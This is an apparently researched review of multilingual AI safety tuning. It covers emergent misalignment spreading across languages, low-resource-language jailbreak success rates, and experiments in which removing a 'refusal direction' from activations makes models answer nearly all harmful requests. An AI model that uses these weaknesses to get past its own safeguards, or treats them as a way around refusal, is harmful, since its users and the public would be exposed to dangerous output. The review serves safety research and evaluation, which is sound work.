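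The English result is evidence against the concern that learning to refuse in Thai and Hindi tends to overwrite safety in English. A model this small would be a likely place to see that effect, yet safety in English usually improved. But the multilingual data probably still contained the English originals, so the result is only weak evidence about tuning on Italian alone.

### Harmful training can spread too

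If safety tuning in one language works through representations that other languages share, harmful training should spread in the same way. The evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found it under many other conditions (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

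*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* extends this to languages. Its researchers trained models with 3.35 billion parameters on harmful English text and tested them in eight languages, including Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight and was strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with a direction the researchers associate with misalignment in general.

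*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes that a single such direction carries over between models trained on different harmful data. Its simpler explanation is that the closer a question is to the training data in the model's internal representation, the more malicious the answer tends to be. Either explanation would fit the retrieval results of Li and colleagues, because in both, the effect of English training depends on how similarly the model represents English and the other language.

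Hausa and Yoruba are low-resource languages, which the toxicity study did not cover. The spread to them shows that English training can change a model's behaviour in such languages, but not that it can make the model refuse in them, because training may remove a model's caution in Hausa more easily than it adds it.

### Languages with little text

The positive results on toxicity and refusals come mostly from languages with plenty of text. Li and colleagues could test only the languages their toxicity classifier supported, which were all high- or medium-resource. None of the languages in Al Sahili's project or in the main tests by Shi and colleagues has as little text as Swahili. Neuwinger and colleagues found gains in languages that were not in their training data but were close to ones that were, though they did not test English-only data. Krasnodębska and colleagues concluded that English-only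 tuning was not enough even for twelve European languages.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that earlier evidence for transfer relies heavily on literal translations of English requests. Its researchers wrote harmful requests in four African languages, both literally and with local expressions, and found that the shared refusal signal broke down for the requests with local expressions. A supporter of the transfer view could reply that the model did not understand those expressions and so could not be expected to refuse the requests.

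That reply does not cover every failure. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a general-knowledge question correctly in a language with less training text, then gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request in the same language. A model can evidently handle a language well enough to be useful in it and still fail to refuse a harmful request. The risk may therefore be greatest in languages that a model handles moderately well, where it can give a harmful answer but does not reliably connect the request with the refusals it learned in English.

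Shi and colleagues also tested Qwen on 315 harmful requests in each of four languages. After full English-only tuning, its unsafe answers fell from 16 to 13 in English, from 27 to 15 in Chinese, and from one to zero in Bengali. In Javanese, they rose from 18 to 27. The increase of nine could be chance, but the Javanese figure also rose, to 25, when the researchers repeated the English tuning with an adapter.

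## The case that safety tuning in one language can harm the others

The interference view predicts results like an increase in unsafe Javanese answers after safety tuning in English. The languages share weights that developers have already tuned for refusal. If every new example is in Italian, nothing in the data corrects a loss of refusal in English or Swahili.

On this view, tuning should improve safety in the languages of the safety data and reduce it in at least some others. A stronger version is that tuning would reduce safety even in languages that have their own examples, because changes that suit one language undo those that suit another. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov saw such conflicts between Arabic and English in their small text-reading models.

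### Three studies in which safety got worse

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to copy the refusals of a safe model into three less safe ones. They had OpenAI's o1-mini answer about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from XSafety, a public set of safety questions, then used LoRA adapters to train each of the other models on those answers. o1-mini looked like a good model to copy because it gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of the requests in MultiJail, a test set with the same 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. The table shows the share of harmful answers from the other three models before and after training.

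| Model | All ten languages | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 5.0% → 21.6% | 2.9% → 16.9% | 5.6% → 24.2% | 7.2% → 25.3% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 5.7% → 8.3% | 2.7% → 4.4% | 6.1% → 7.9% | 8.0% → 14.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 12.5% → 13.9% | 8.6% → 9.2% | 10.2% → 13.8% | 20.2% → 20.4% |

Over five runs, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, so chance does not explain either rise. Llama's rise was not significant, and in three of its four runs the rate was slightly below the starting level. But in those three runs Llama also gave fewer safe answers than before, because more of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant.

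Gemma got worse even in languages with thousands of training examples of their own. The published averages imply that its rate of harmful answers in English rose from about 3% to about 17%.

In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) tuned small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on either English safety data alone or English and Italian data together. Most of the models did worse on safety in Italian than in English. English-only tuning sometimes failed to make them safer in Italian, and it made some models perform worse than before. Bilingual tuning repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Rewording the instructions given to the model, which requires no training, generally worked.

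The widest survey of such losses is *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, by Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 harmless English requests with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then tuned copies of six small models on one language at a time. They compared 357 models, including repeat runs and variations, and tested each copy on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language it was tuned on. After training on Portuguese, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as it had before.

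Supporters of the interference view can therefore point to losses in three families of models, after training on one language and on ten. But the mix of languages may not be what causes a loss after multilingual tuning. There are at least four possible causes, and a team that misidentifies the cause might discard its Italian examples when it only needed to rewrite the answers.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Who made it |
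|---|---|---|
| Forgetting after any further training | Safety data against the same amount of harmless data | Hawkins and colleagues trained on harmless data, but not on safety data |
| Poor example answers | The same requests in the same languages, with different answers | Zhang and colleagues, in part |
| Weak translation | The same examples before and after native speakers correct them | None of the three studies |
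| Competition between languages | The same number of examples, with some of the English ones replaced by another language | Wu and Brandao compared English-only with bilingual safety data; Hawkins and colleagues compared languages using harmless data |

### Forgetting after any further training

The experiment by Hawkins and colleagues shows how much safety a model can lose when its new training has nothing to do with safety. Because they used no safety data, it cannot show that learning to refuse in one language harms safety in another.

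Both the training and the test behind the fourfold rise in Portuguese were in Portuguese, so the rise is not an effect of one language on another. When Hawkins and colleagues tested copies of the same Gemma model in English, those trained on other languages generally complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. The fourfold ratio also exaggerates the change, because models usually started out complying less often in other languages than in English.

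The smallest models do show an effect across languages when tested in English. The researchers trained them at a strong setting and at a mild one, where the adapter's changes counted a quarter as much. These are the shares of harmful English requests the models complied with.

| Model and setting | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B), strong | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
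| Gemma 3 (1B), mild | 30.2% | 44.1% | 36.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), strong | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), mild | 34.5% | 35.0% | 42.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B), strong | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B), mild | 83.2% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 46.0% |

The English results serve as a control because they show what the same examples do without a change of language. In Gemma's strong setting, English data raised compliance by 35 points and Portuguese data by 42, so most of the harm would have happened with English data too. In the mild setting, Portuguese data did less harm than English data.

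Llama's results fit the interference view better. Training on English data hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests, while Portuguese and Hindi data raised compliance by about 8 points in the mild setting and 15 or 16 in the strong one. Training in another language therefore reduced its safety in English more than extra training alone did. This may not hold for larger models, since English data did more harm than Hindi data in English tests of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests after every kind of training, but also with fewer harmless ones, so training probably damaged the model overall.

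Zhang and colleagues did not train a copy on harmless data, so their results cannot show how much of Gemma's loss was due to forgetting. They consider forgetting the most important cause and point to scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in English. Training on answers to safety questions evidently damaged this unrelated skill, as Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, Gemma's from 60.6% to 53.0% and Qwen's from 92.1% to 87.5%.

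But damage to arithmetic doesn't reliably predict damage to safety. Llama lost as many points in arithmetic as Gemma did, yet its rate of harmful answers barely changed. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between changes in safety and changes in general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tried learning rates as low as a twentieth of their usual one, but this didn't make the models safer overall.

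### Poor example answers

Safe answers can be bad training examples. Besides requests for dangerous instructions, XSafety includes role-play and questions about controversial history, and o1-mini often answered these last two types at length. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it replied that no benefit of his policies could be separated from his crimes. After training on such answers, Gemma responded to the same question by listing ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including anti-Semitism.

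Zhang and colleagues call these "boundary" answers, which are harmless but discuss harmful material closely. They had another model sort o1-mini's answers, and it classed 57% as simple refusals, 33% as boundary answers and 10% as neither. They then trained the three models again on the simple refusals alone. These are the resulting rates of harmful answers.

| Model | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals |
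|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Qwen and Llama ended up safer than they started even though they still learned from many languages at once, so mixing languages was not enough to make them less safe. Gemma still gave more than twice as many harmful answers as before, so something else must have contributed to its loss of safety. Arithmetic scores stayed about as low as they were after the first round of training.

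Removing the boundary answers also cut the training set from 28,190 examples to 16,115, which left less training to cause forgetting. It removed the answers classed as neither refusals nor boundary answers, including any harmful or irrelevant replies from o1-mini. Since only refusals remained, the models may have learned to refuse more requests of every kind, which the study did not test. A better control would keep every request and rewrite the boundary answers as simple refusals.

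Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, paired XSafety prompts with different answers, written by GPT-4o with instructions to refuse unsafe requests politely. They also tuned Llama 3 (8B) and tested it on MultiJail, but counted invalid answers as failures along with harmful ones. Failures fell from 21.2% to 8.5%. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, failures counted the same way rose from 22.7% to an average of 26.6%.

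The same model started from nearly the same level of safety in both experiments, but became safer in one and less safe in the other. Better answers are a plausible reason, but Qin and colleagues also used only four of the ten languages, trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and used a learning rate at most a tenth as high.

### Weak translation

Bad translations could make a model less safe in several ways. A mistranslated request may no longer be harmful, so the model learns to refuse harmless requests. A garbled answer may teach it to write nonsense. Neither problem would show that safety training in one language inherently harms safety in others, because correcting the translations would fix both.

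Translation errors are unlikely to explain the losses that Zhang and colleagues found. Professional translators had proofread the XSafety prompts twice, and Qin and colleagues cite a check of a tenth of the translations, in which more than 99% passed. Nobody had to translate the answers, because o1-mini answered the translated prompts directly. Its writing in Bengali or Hindi may still have been worse than in English.

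Bad translation does not seem to explain the harm. Hawkins and colleagues machine-translated their training data and had native speakers check a tenth of it. The reviewers judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with 1% or 2% in every other language. Yet in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, Irish was the only training language that did not sharply increase compliance with harmful requests. Portuguese, with 1% of its examples judged inaccurate, produced the fourfold rise in the larger Gemma.

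This evidence is indirect, because Irish differs from Portuguese in more than the quality of its translations. A model that knows little Irish may learn less from Irish text. To isolate the effect of translation quality, Hawkins and colleagues would have had to correct the Irish examples and train again.

Translation can also distort the test. For tests outside English, an automatic judge labelled each model's answers after they were translated back into English. In a sample of 100 answers per language, these translations kept the meaning at least 91% of the time in six languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. Measured changes in those two languages are therefore less reliable.

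### Competition between languages

To show that Italian examples compete with English ones, a study would have to replace some English safety examples with Italian ones, keep the total the same, and find that the model became less safe in English. Wu and Brandao came closest by comparing English-only with bilingual tuning. They found that bilingual tuning did worse than other remedies, but this does not establish competition, because a model can be less safe than one with a well-worded prompt and still be safer than it was before tuning. Competition cannot explain the cases where English-only tuning made a model less safe, because the safety data contained no second language. If such a model became less safe only in Italian, the English data would still have interfered with Italian. If it became less safe in both languages, forgetting or poor examples would be a simpler explanation.

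Zhang and colleagues trained on all ten languages together, without an English-only run for comparison, so they could not measure whether those languages competed. They also tested languages that were missing from the training data, and singled out Swahili and Javanese. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid. Afterwards, Qwen gave fewer invalid answers and correspondingly more harmful ones. It had become better at writing Swahili without learning to refuse in it, which is dangerous for users but is not a loss of earlier safety. Llama, trained on the same data, gave slightly fewer harmful answers in both languages and 77% more safe answers in Javanese.

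The pattern the interference view predicts appears most clearly in a different model, Llama 2 (7B), which Qin and colleagues tuned on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. These are its failure rates on MultiJail, again counting both harmful and invalid answers.

| Test language | In the safety data? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese | Yes | 6.0% | 0.6% |
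| Arabic | Yes | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Bengali | Yes | 49.5% | 12.4% |
| Italian | No | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Vietnamese | No | 12.7% | 5.7% |
| Korean | No | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| Javanese | No | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Thai | No | 51.4% | 95.9% |
| Swahili | No | 32.1% | 94.9% |

Safety got much worse in two of the six held-out languages, Thai and Swahili, but in none of the languages in the safety data. Chance cannot explain this, because failure rates in both languages also rose above 95% on a second test set of 500 requests. Most of the failures were probably harmful answers, since Qin and colleagues report that invalid answers were negligible except in Swahili for the Qwen models. However, the result depended on the training method. When they used Direct Preference Optimization on the same requests, the failure rate was 50.5% in Thai and 24.4% in Swahili, both slightly lower than before tuning.

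Their results for Qwen3 (8B) are less consistent. The failure rate in Javanese, a held-out language, rose from 19.7% to 35.9% on MultiJail but fell from 18.0% to 16.6% on the second test set. Because the rate rose on only one test set, this is weak evidence that the tuning harmed safety in Javanese generally.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports a smaller loss in a test that counts only answers flagged as unsafe by a safety classifier. After a form of multilingual preference tuning, Llama 3.2 (1B) gave fewer unsafe answers in seven languages. In Chinese, for example, they fell from 61 to 22 out of 313. But in Hebrew they rose from 109 to 135. That rise is only a little larger than chance could produce, but it shows how a better average can hide a possible loss in one language.

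The team with the Italian examples could tell most of these causes apart by training four copies of its model. One copy would get the 3,000 Italian safety examples and another the same examples in English. The other two would get the same number of harmless examples, one in Italian and one in English. None of these studies made the full comparison. If all four copies became less safe in English, the likely cause would be further training of any kind. If only the two trained on safety examples did, the team should check the answers in those examples. If only the two trained in Italian did, the cause would lie in the Italian text, and the team could have native speakers correct it and then train again. If only the copy trained on Italian safety examples did, that would be the best evidence that learning to refuse in Italian weakens refusal in English.

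## The case that each language needs safety data of its own

People who think each language needs its own safety data doubt that safety tuning in one language helps in every other. The benefit may be weaker in languages the model understands poorly, and for local harms, such as propaganda for a militia known only in one region, that safety data written elsewhere never mentions. They can still accept that tuning a model on English makes it safer in French, and that tuning in one language seldom makes another less safe.

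These problems need different data. If the model understands Swahili poorly, the team from the earlier example could translate its English examples into Swahili. Translations will not help much with local harms, for which the team needs examples from people who know East Africa.

### Tuning on English, Chinese and Korean

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much safety data affects safety in languages it does not include. They fine-tuned two models on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean, mixed with general instructions, and tested them in those languages and seven others. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on MultiJail before and after supervised fine-tuning.

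| Test language | In the safety data? | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 13% → 1% | 4% → 0% |
| Chinese | Yes | 13% → 2% | 3% → 1% |
| Korean | Yes | 37% → 2% | 5% → 0% |
| Italian | No | 11% → 0% | 6% → 0% |
| Vietnamese | No | 14% → 4% | 5% → 1% |
| Arabic | No | 11% → 4% | 8% → 0% |
| Thai | No | 17% → 2% | 3% → 0% |
| Javanese | No | 9% → 4% | 8% → 8% |
| Bengali | No | 39% → 16% | 27% → 13% |
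| Swahili | No | 46% → 38% | 56% → 51% |

Llama's rate in Thai fell by 88% without any Thai examples, nearly as much as in Korean, which had examples of its own. In Swahili, Llama's rate fell by only 17% and Qwen's by only 9%. These small improvements could be chance, because nearly all the published rates are whole percentages, which suggests that each language was tested with about 100 requests. On a second test set, translated from the public HarmBench collection, the Swahili rate fell from 58% to 45% in Llama and from 86% to 67% in Qwen, but it was still far higher than in any other language.

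A shortage of training text cannot be the whole explanation, because Bengali is also a low-resource language and its rate fell by more than half in both models.

The runs strongly support the claim that tuning rarely harms other languages. Yang and colleagues also tried five kinds of preference tuning, bringing the total to six methods. They tested these on two models with two test sets in seven held-out languages, which gives 168 comparisons with the untuned models. The ASR rose in only one comparison, by one point. The collapse that Qin and colleagues saw in Thai and Swahili after fine-tuning Llama 2, an older model, did not recur.

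The evidence that Swahili needs Swahili data is weaker. One of the preference methods, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. With the same three training languages, it cut Llama's Swahili rate to 19%, half the rate after supervised fine-tuning. So at least some of Llama's weakness in Swahili after supervised fine-tuning came from the training method. In Qwen, however, KTO left the rate at 57%.

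None of the runs included Swahili data either, so although three other languages were not enough, we can't tell how much better Swahili examples would have done. Krasnodębska and colleagues made that kind of comparison for Latvian and found that English pairs worked about as well as Latvian ones. The same may not hold for Swahili, which has far less text online.

The Swahili figures are also the least reliable in the table. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and when people checked 200 of its labels, it was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% in Swahili.

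### Understanding a language and recognising harm in it

To find out why Swahili lagged behind, the researchers looked at how the models represent requests internally. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers. The researchers fed in the same requests in several languages and measured how the resulting lists clustered at each layer. Their measure, the silhouette score, compares two distances for every request:

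silhouette score = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

Here *a* is the average distance from the request to the other members of its group, and *b* is the average distance from the request to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated. The researchers calculated the score twice at each layer, grouping the requests first by meaning and then by language.

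In the early and late layers, requests in the same language lay close together regardless of topic. In the middle layers, a question about building a bomb lay closer to its translations than to other questions in its language. The researchers call the layer where meaning most outweighs language the "semantic bottleneck". It is layer 14 of 32 in Llama and 19 of 28 in Qwen.

They then trained a small classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the numbers at that layer. They trained it on English, Chinese and Korean and tested it on Swahili. Its accuracy depended on how well the underlying model did on a Swahili version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the Qwen2.5 family, this curve fitted the results:

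accuracy at recognising harm = *c* × (1 − *a* × e^(−*b* × MMLU accuracy))

In this formula, *c* is the highest accuracy the classifier can approach, while *a* and *b* (unrelated to the distances above) set where the curve starts and how fast it flattens. Suppose, with invented values, that *c* is 0.95, *a* is 3.5 and *b* is 8. A model that scores 25% on MMLU would then recognise harm 50% of the time, and both scores are no better than guessing. At an MMLU score of 40% it would recognise harm 81% of the time, at 55% it would reach 91%, and at 70% only 94%.

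The benefit of safety training in one language for safety in another rises steeply as the model gains basic competence in the second language, then levels off. The steep rise supports the case for separate safety data, because a model that barely understands Swahili cannot apply what it learned about harm in English. Moderate competence is enough for most of the benefit, though, which supports relying on transfer.

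The curve fits very closely (R² = 0.988, where 1 would be perfect), and R² averaged about 0.90 in further tests with Thai and the Qwen3 family. But the researchers list only six Qwen2.5 models, and a curve with three adjustable constants can closely fit so few points even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The models that know more Swahili are also generally larger, so the curve cannot separate the effect of knowing Swahili from that of general ability.

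Even if the curve is right, Swahili safety data may not be what a model on its steep part needs. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues found that researchers in several studies attribute poor transfer to the original training text, and they expect safety methods to bring only small gains until models are trained on more text in the neglected languages. A model that cannot tell a dangerous Swahili request from a harmless one would need ordinary Swahili text first, because training it on 3,000 Swahili refusals might teach it to refuse Swahili requests in general.

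### A reply that uses no Swahili safety data

The classifier is also the basis of LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment), the method that Yang and colleagues propose. They first find the layer where meaning dominates, then freeze the model and train the classifier on that layer. Finally, they tune the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. If the classifier flags a request, the system precedes the answer with a short English note stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language.

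All the safety data is again in English, Chinese and Korean. These are the results for Swahili on MultiJail.

| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 46% | 56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 51% |
| Best of the five preference methods | 19% | 44% |
| LASA | 8% | 13% |

This is the best evidence so far against the claim that Swahili needs its own data. Both models' representations of Swahili evidently held enough information for a classifier trained on other languages to detect most of the harmful content, but ordinary tuning had not trained the models to use it to refuse. The results depended on which layer the classifier used. On Llama's final layer, where representations cluster by language, average ASR across the ten languages was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the chosen layer and 4.4% for KTO without a classifier.

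The comparison is not quite even, though, because LASA's classifier keeps running while people use the model and signals when the model should refuse. The other methods have no such signal. LASA's success therefore doesn't show that a team could get the same result by adding English examples to ordinary safety tuning. A gap between languages also remained. With LASA, Qwen's rate was 1% or less in English, but in Swahili it was 13% on MultiJail and 25% on HarmBench. In Bengali, LASA was no better on HarmBench than the best preference method.

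A classifier that flagged too many Swahili requests would also lower the attack success rate. The researchers checked that performance on general knowledge, conversation and arithmetic did not drop overall, but those tests do not contain the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones.

LASA also works less well when a request only hints at its meaning. The researchers rewrote harmful requests using emoji. When the emoji matched the original almost word for word, LASA cut the ASR from 29% to 3%. When the emoji only hinted at the meaning, LASA cut it from 33% to 11%, and one of the preference methods did better, at 4%. Requests that depend on local knowledge could cause a similar problem, since their wording may not sound dangerous to an outsider.

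### Safety in English as a guide to other languages

If safety carried over fully between languages, a developer could test a model in English and trust the result in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues checked this with MSafeTemp, a dataset they built from templates. For one part of it, they translated 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into 59 other languages. They also made localized versions, which replace a general term with a real group, institution or event from the relevant culture. Harmless versions measure over-refusal.

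| Model | ASR, original English | ASR, translated | ASR, localized | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus (8B) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus (70B) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
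| Apertus 1.5 (8B) | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Testing Olmo only in English, where it had a perfect score, would not have revealed its failures in other languages. Llama, by contrast, gave harmful answers more than twice as often in English as in translation. Gemma also did better in translation on this test, but on a second set of 500 requests, drawn from the WildGuardMix collection, its ASR rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation.

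*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail and found that 22, like Llama, were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme gaps between languages. Other models are much more vulnerable in low-resource languages than in English. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in 78 low-resource languages and found that requests a model had handled safely in English succeeded in translation 22% to 44% of the time on average, depending on the model.

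Qwen3.5 is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that each language needs its own safety data. It was almost equally safe in English and in translation, and it refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests. At least on this test, then, a model can be safe across 60 languages without refusing everything. The result doesn't show how Qwen's developers achieved this, and they may have used safety data in many languages. On WildGuardMix, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart, Qwen's over-refusal rose to 17.0%, and GPT-OSS's to 45.1%.

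These averages, like those in developers' own reports, could hide a weakness in one language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but gives only one combined rate. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), 94.67% of the answers were harmless. If each language had the same number of requests, the model could have failed about 5% of the time in every language, or about 37% of the time in one and never in the others. With the instructions used in Anthropic's own app, 99.53% of the answers were harmless, so the largest possible gap is much smaller. The tests also included no language with as little text online as Swahili.

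### Harms that exist in only one place

Translated safety data can test whether a model recognises a familiar danger in an unfamiliar language, but it cannot add dangers that the original writers did not know about. Researchers therefore distinguish global harms, such as bomb-making instructions, which are dangerous everywhere, from local harms, such as a slur against one community that people elsewhere may not recognise. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha et al., 2024) examines this distinction in aligning models with both global and local preferences.

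For most models, the localized requests in MSafeTemp succeeded less often on average than the translated ones, the opposite of what we would expect if models knew less about local harms. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared matching requests, localization lowered the attack success rate in five of seven models on the HarmBench requests and in six of seven on the WildGuardMix ones. It raised the rate in the 8-billion-parameter Apertus and in an instruction-tuned Olmo model.

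However, the two kinds of request often succeeded on different harmful tasks. The researchers changed only the local or general term and kept the rest of the wording fixed. Of the tasks that succeeded with at least one kind of term, only 40% to 45% succeeded with both. About a quarter succeeded only with local terms, so a developer who tested only translations would have missed them.

Some of those extra failures may be unrelated to culture. Trying any new term gives a request another chance to succeed, and the researchers also found that testing one term per template missed about half of the templates that could break a model. To isolate the effect of local knowledge, they would have to compare local terms with a second set of general ones.

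The test may also understate the problem. Gemma 4 wrote the lists of local groups and events, and one of Google's Gemini models checked them. The test could not include local harms that were missing from both models' knowledge, and safety data from other countries is least likely to cover those harms. Refusal signals also broke down when requests used local expressions in four African languages, which suggests that model-written lists may miss the hardest cases.

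Some local harms come from answers to harmless requests. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The same model gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of the translated requests in MSafeTemp. Someone who asks whether a product is safe should get a correct answer, so training the model to refuse more often would not fix this. The model needs to train on examples, or ordinary text, that contain the local facts.

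Some direct evidence favors local data over translated data, though it comes from separate models that screen requests and answers for harm. Lemofouet and colleagues report that CultureGuard, a screening model trained on 386,000 culturally adapted examples in nine languages, outperformed models trained on translated English data. LionGuard 2, a screening model for Singapore, got worse when its developers simply translated training data. But CultureGuard also worked in languages it had not seen in training, and in the tuning experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues, languages left out of the training data gained nearly as much as those included. Local examples can therefore be worth buying even if the team cannot afford them for every language.

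## Is refusal stored once or separately for each language?

If a language model uses one mechanism to refuse in every language, safety data in Italian could strengthen the mechanism that refuses harmful requests in Swahili. If each language has its own mechanism, developers would have to train each one. Researchers study this by recording a model's activations (the numbers its layers produce) and changing them to see whether the model still refuses.

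In the open models studied, a single mechanism seems able to produce refusals in nearly every language, but harmful requests in some low-resource languages seldom trigger it.

### How to measure a refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers give a model some harmful requests and some harmless ones, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

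Real activations contain thousands of numbers. This invented example has two.

| Language | Harmful average | Harmless average | Difference | Cosine with English | Share of the English signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 1 | 100% |
| Italian | (4, 4.5) | (2, 3) | (2, 1.5) | 1 | 50% |
| Swahili | (4, 2) | (1, 5) | (3, −3) | 0.14 | 12% |

The cosine measures whether two differences point the same way, whatever their length. It is 1 if they do, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing directions. The last column measures how far harmful requests in each language move along the English direction, as a fraction of how far English ones move. For Swahili, this fraction is (4 × 3 + 3 × −3) ÷ (4 × 4 + 3 × 3), or 3 ÷ 25.

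Italian requests here move in the same direction as English ones but only half as far, so some may not reach the point where the model refuses. The model also distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Swahili, but mostly along a different direction.

A difference in averages may accompany refusal without causing it. To check, researchers weaken or strengthen the activations along the direction while the model is answering. If weakening them makes refusals rarer and strengthening them makes refusals more common, the direction helps cause refusal.

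Even in English, describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several distinct directions in Gemma 2 (9B) for different reasons to refuse. Strengthening any of them affected behaviour in much the same way. But when the researchers removed the safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety, such as those with missing information.

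### One direction across 14 languages

The main evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They machine-translated English requests into 13 languages and tested models from four families with 572 harmful requests per language. Removing the refusal direction measured in English made the models answer many more harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing a direction measured in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. With any of these removed, three models answered roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests in every language where they normally refuse. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 (9B) cut harmful answers to zero in most languages.

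Yoruba was the exception. Gemma normally answered 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English, and adding the English direction only reduced the Yoruba figure to 28%.

A shared refusal direction would not by itself explain why Llama 3.1 (8B) answered 29% of harmful requests in Korean and only 2% in English. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. In Llama, the silhouette score for this separation was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But Llama answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, and it answered 83% in Yoruba, where the separation was clearer (0.32). Poor separation, at least by this measure, therefore can't fully explain the differences between languages.

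Before measuring each language's refusal direction, the researchers also left out harmful requests that a model was not inclined to refuse. This gives a cleaner estimate but less information about the harmful requests that models don't refuse.

### Directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 (14B) with three more low-resource languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered after she removed the refusal direction measured in each language.

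| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions changed refusal in nearly every language. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably change it in any language. That conclusion fits Bashkir better than Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian.

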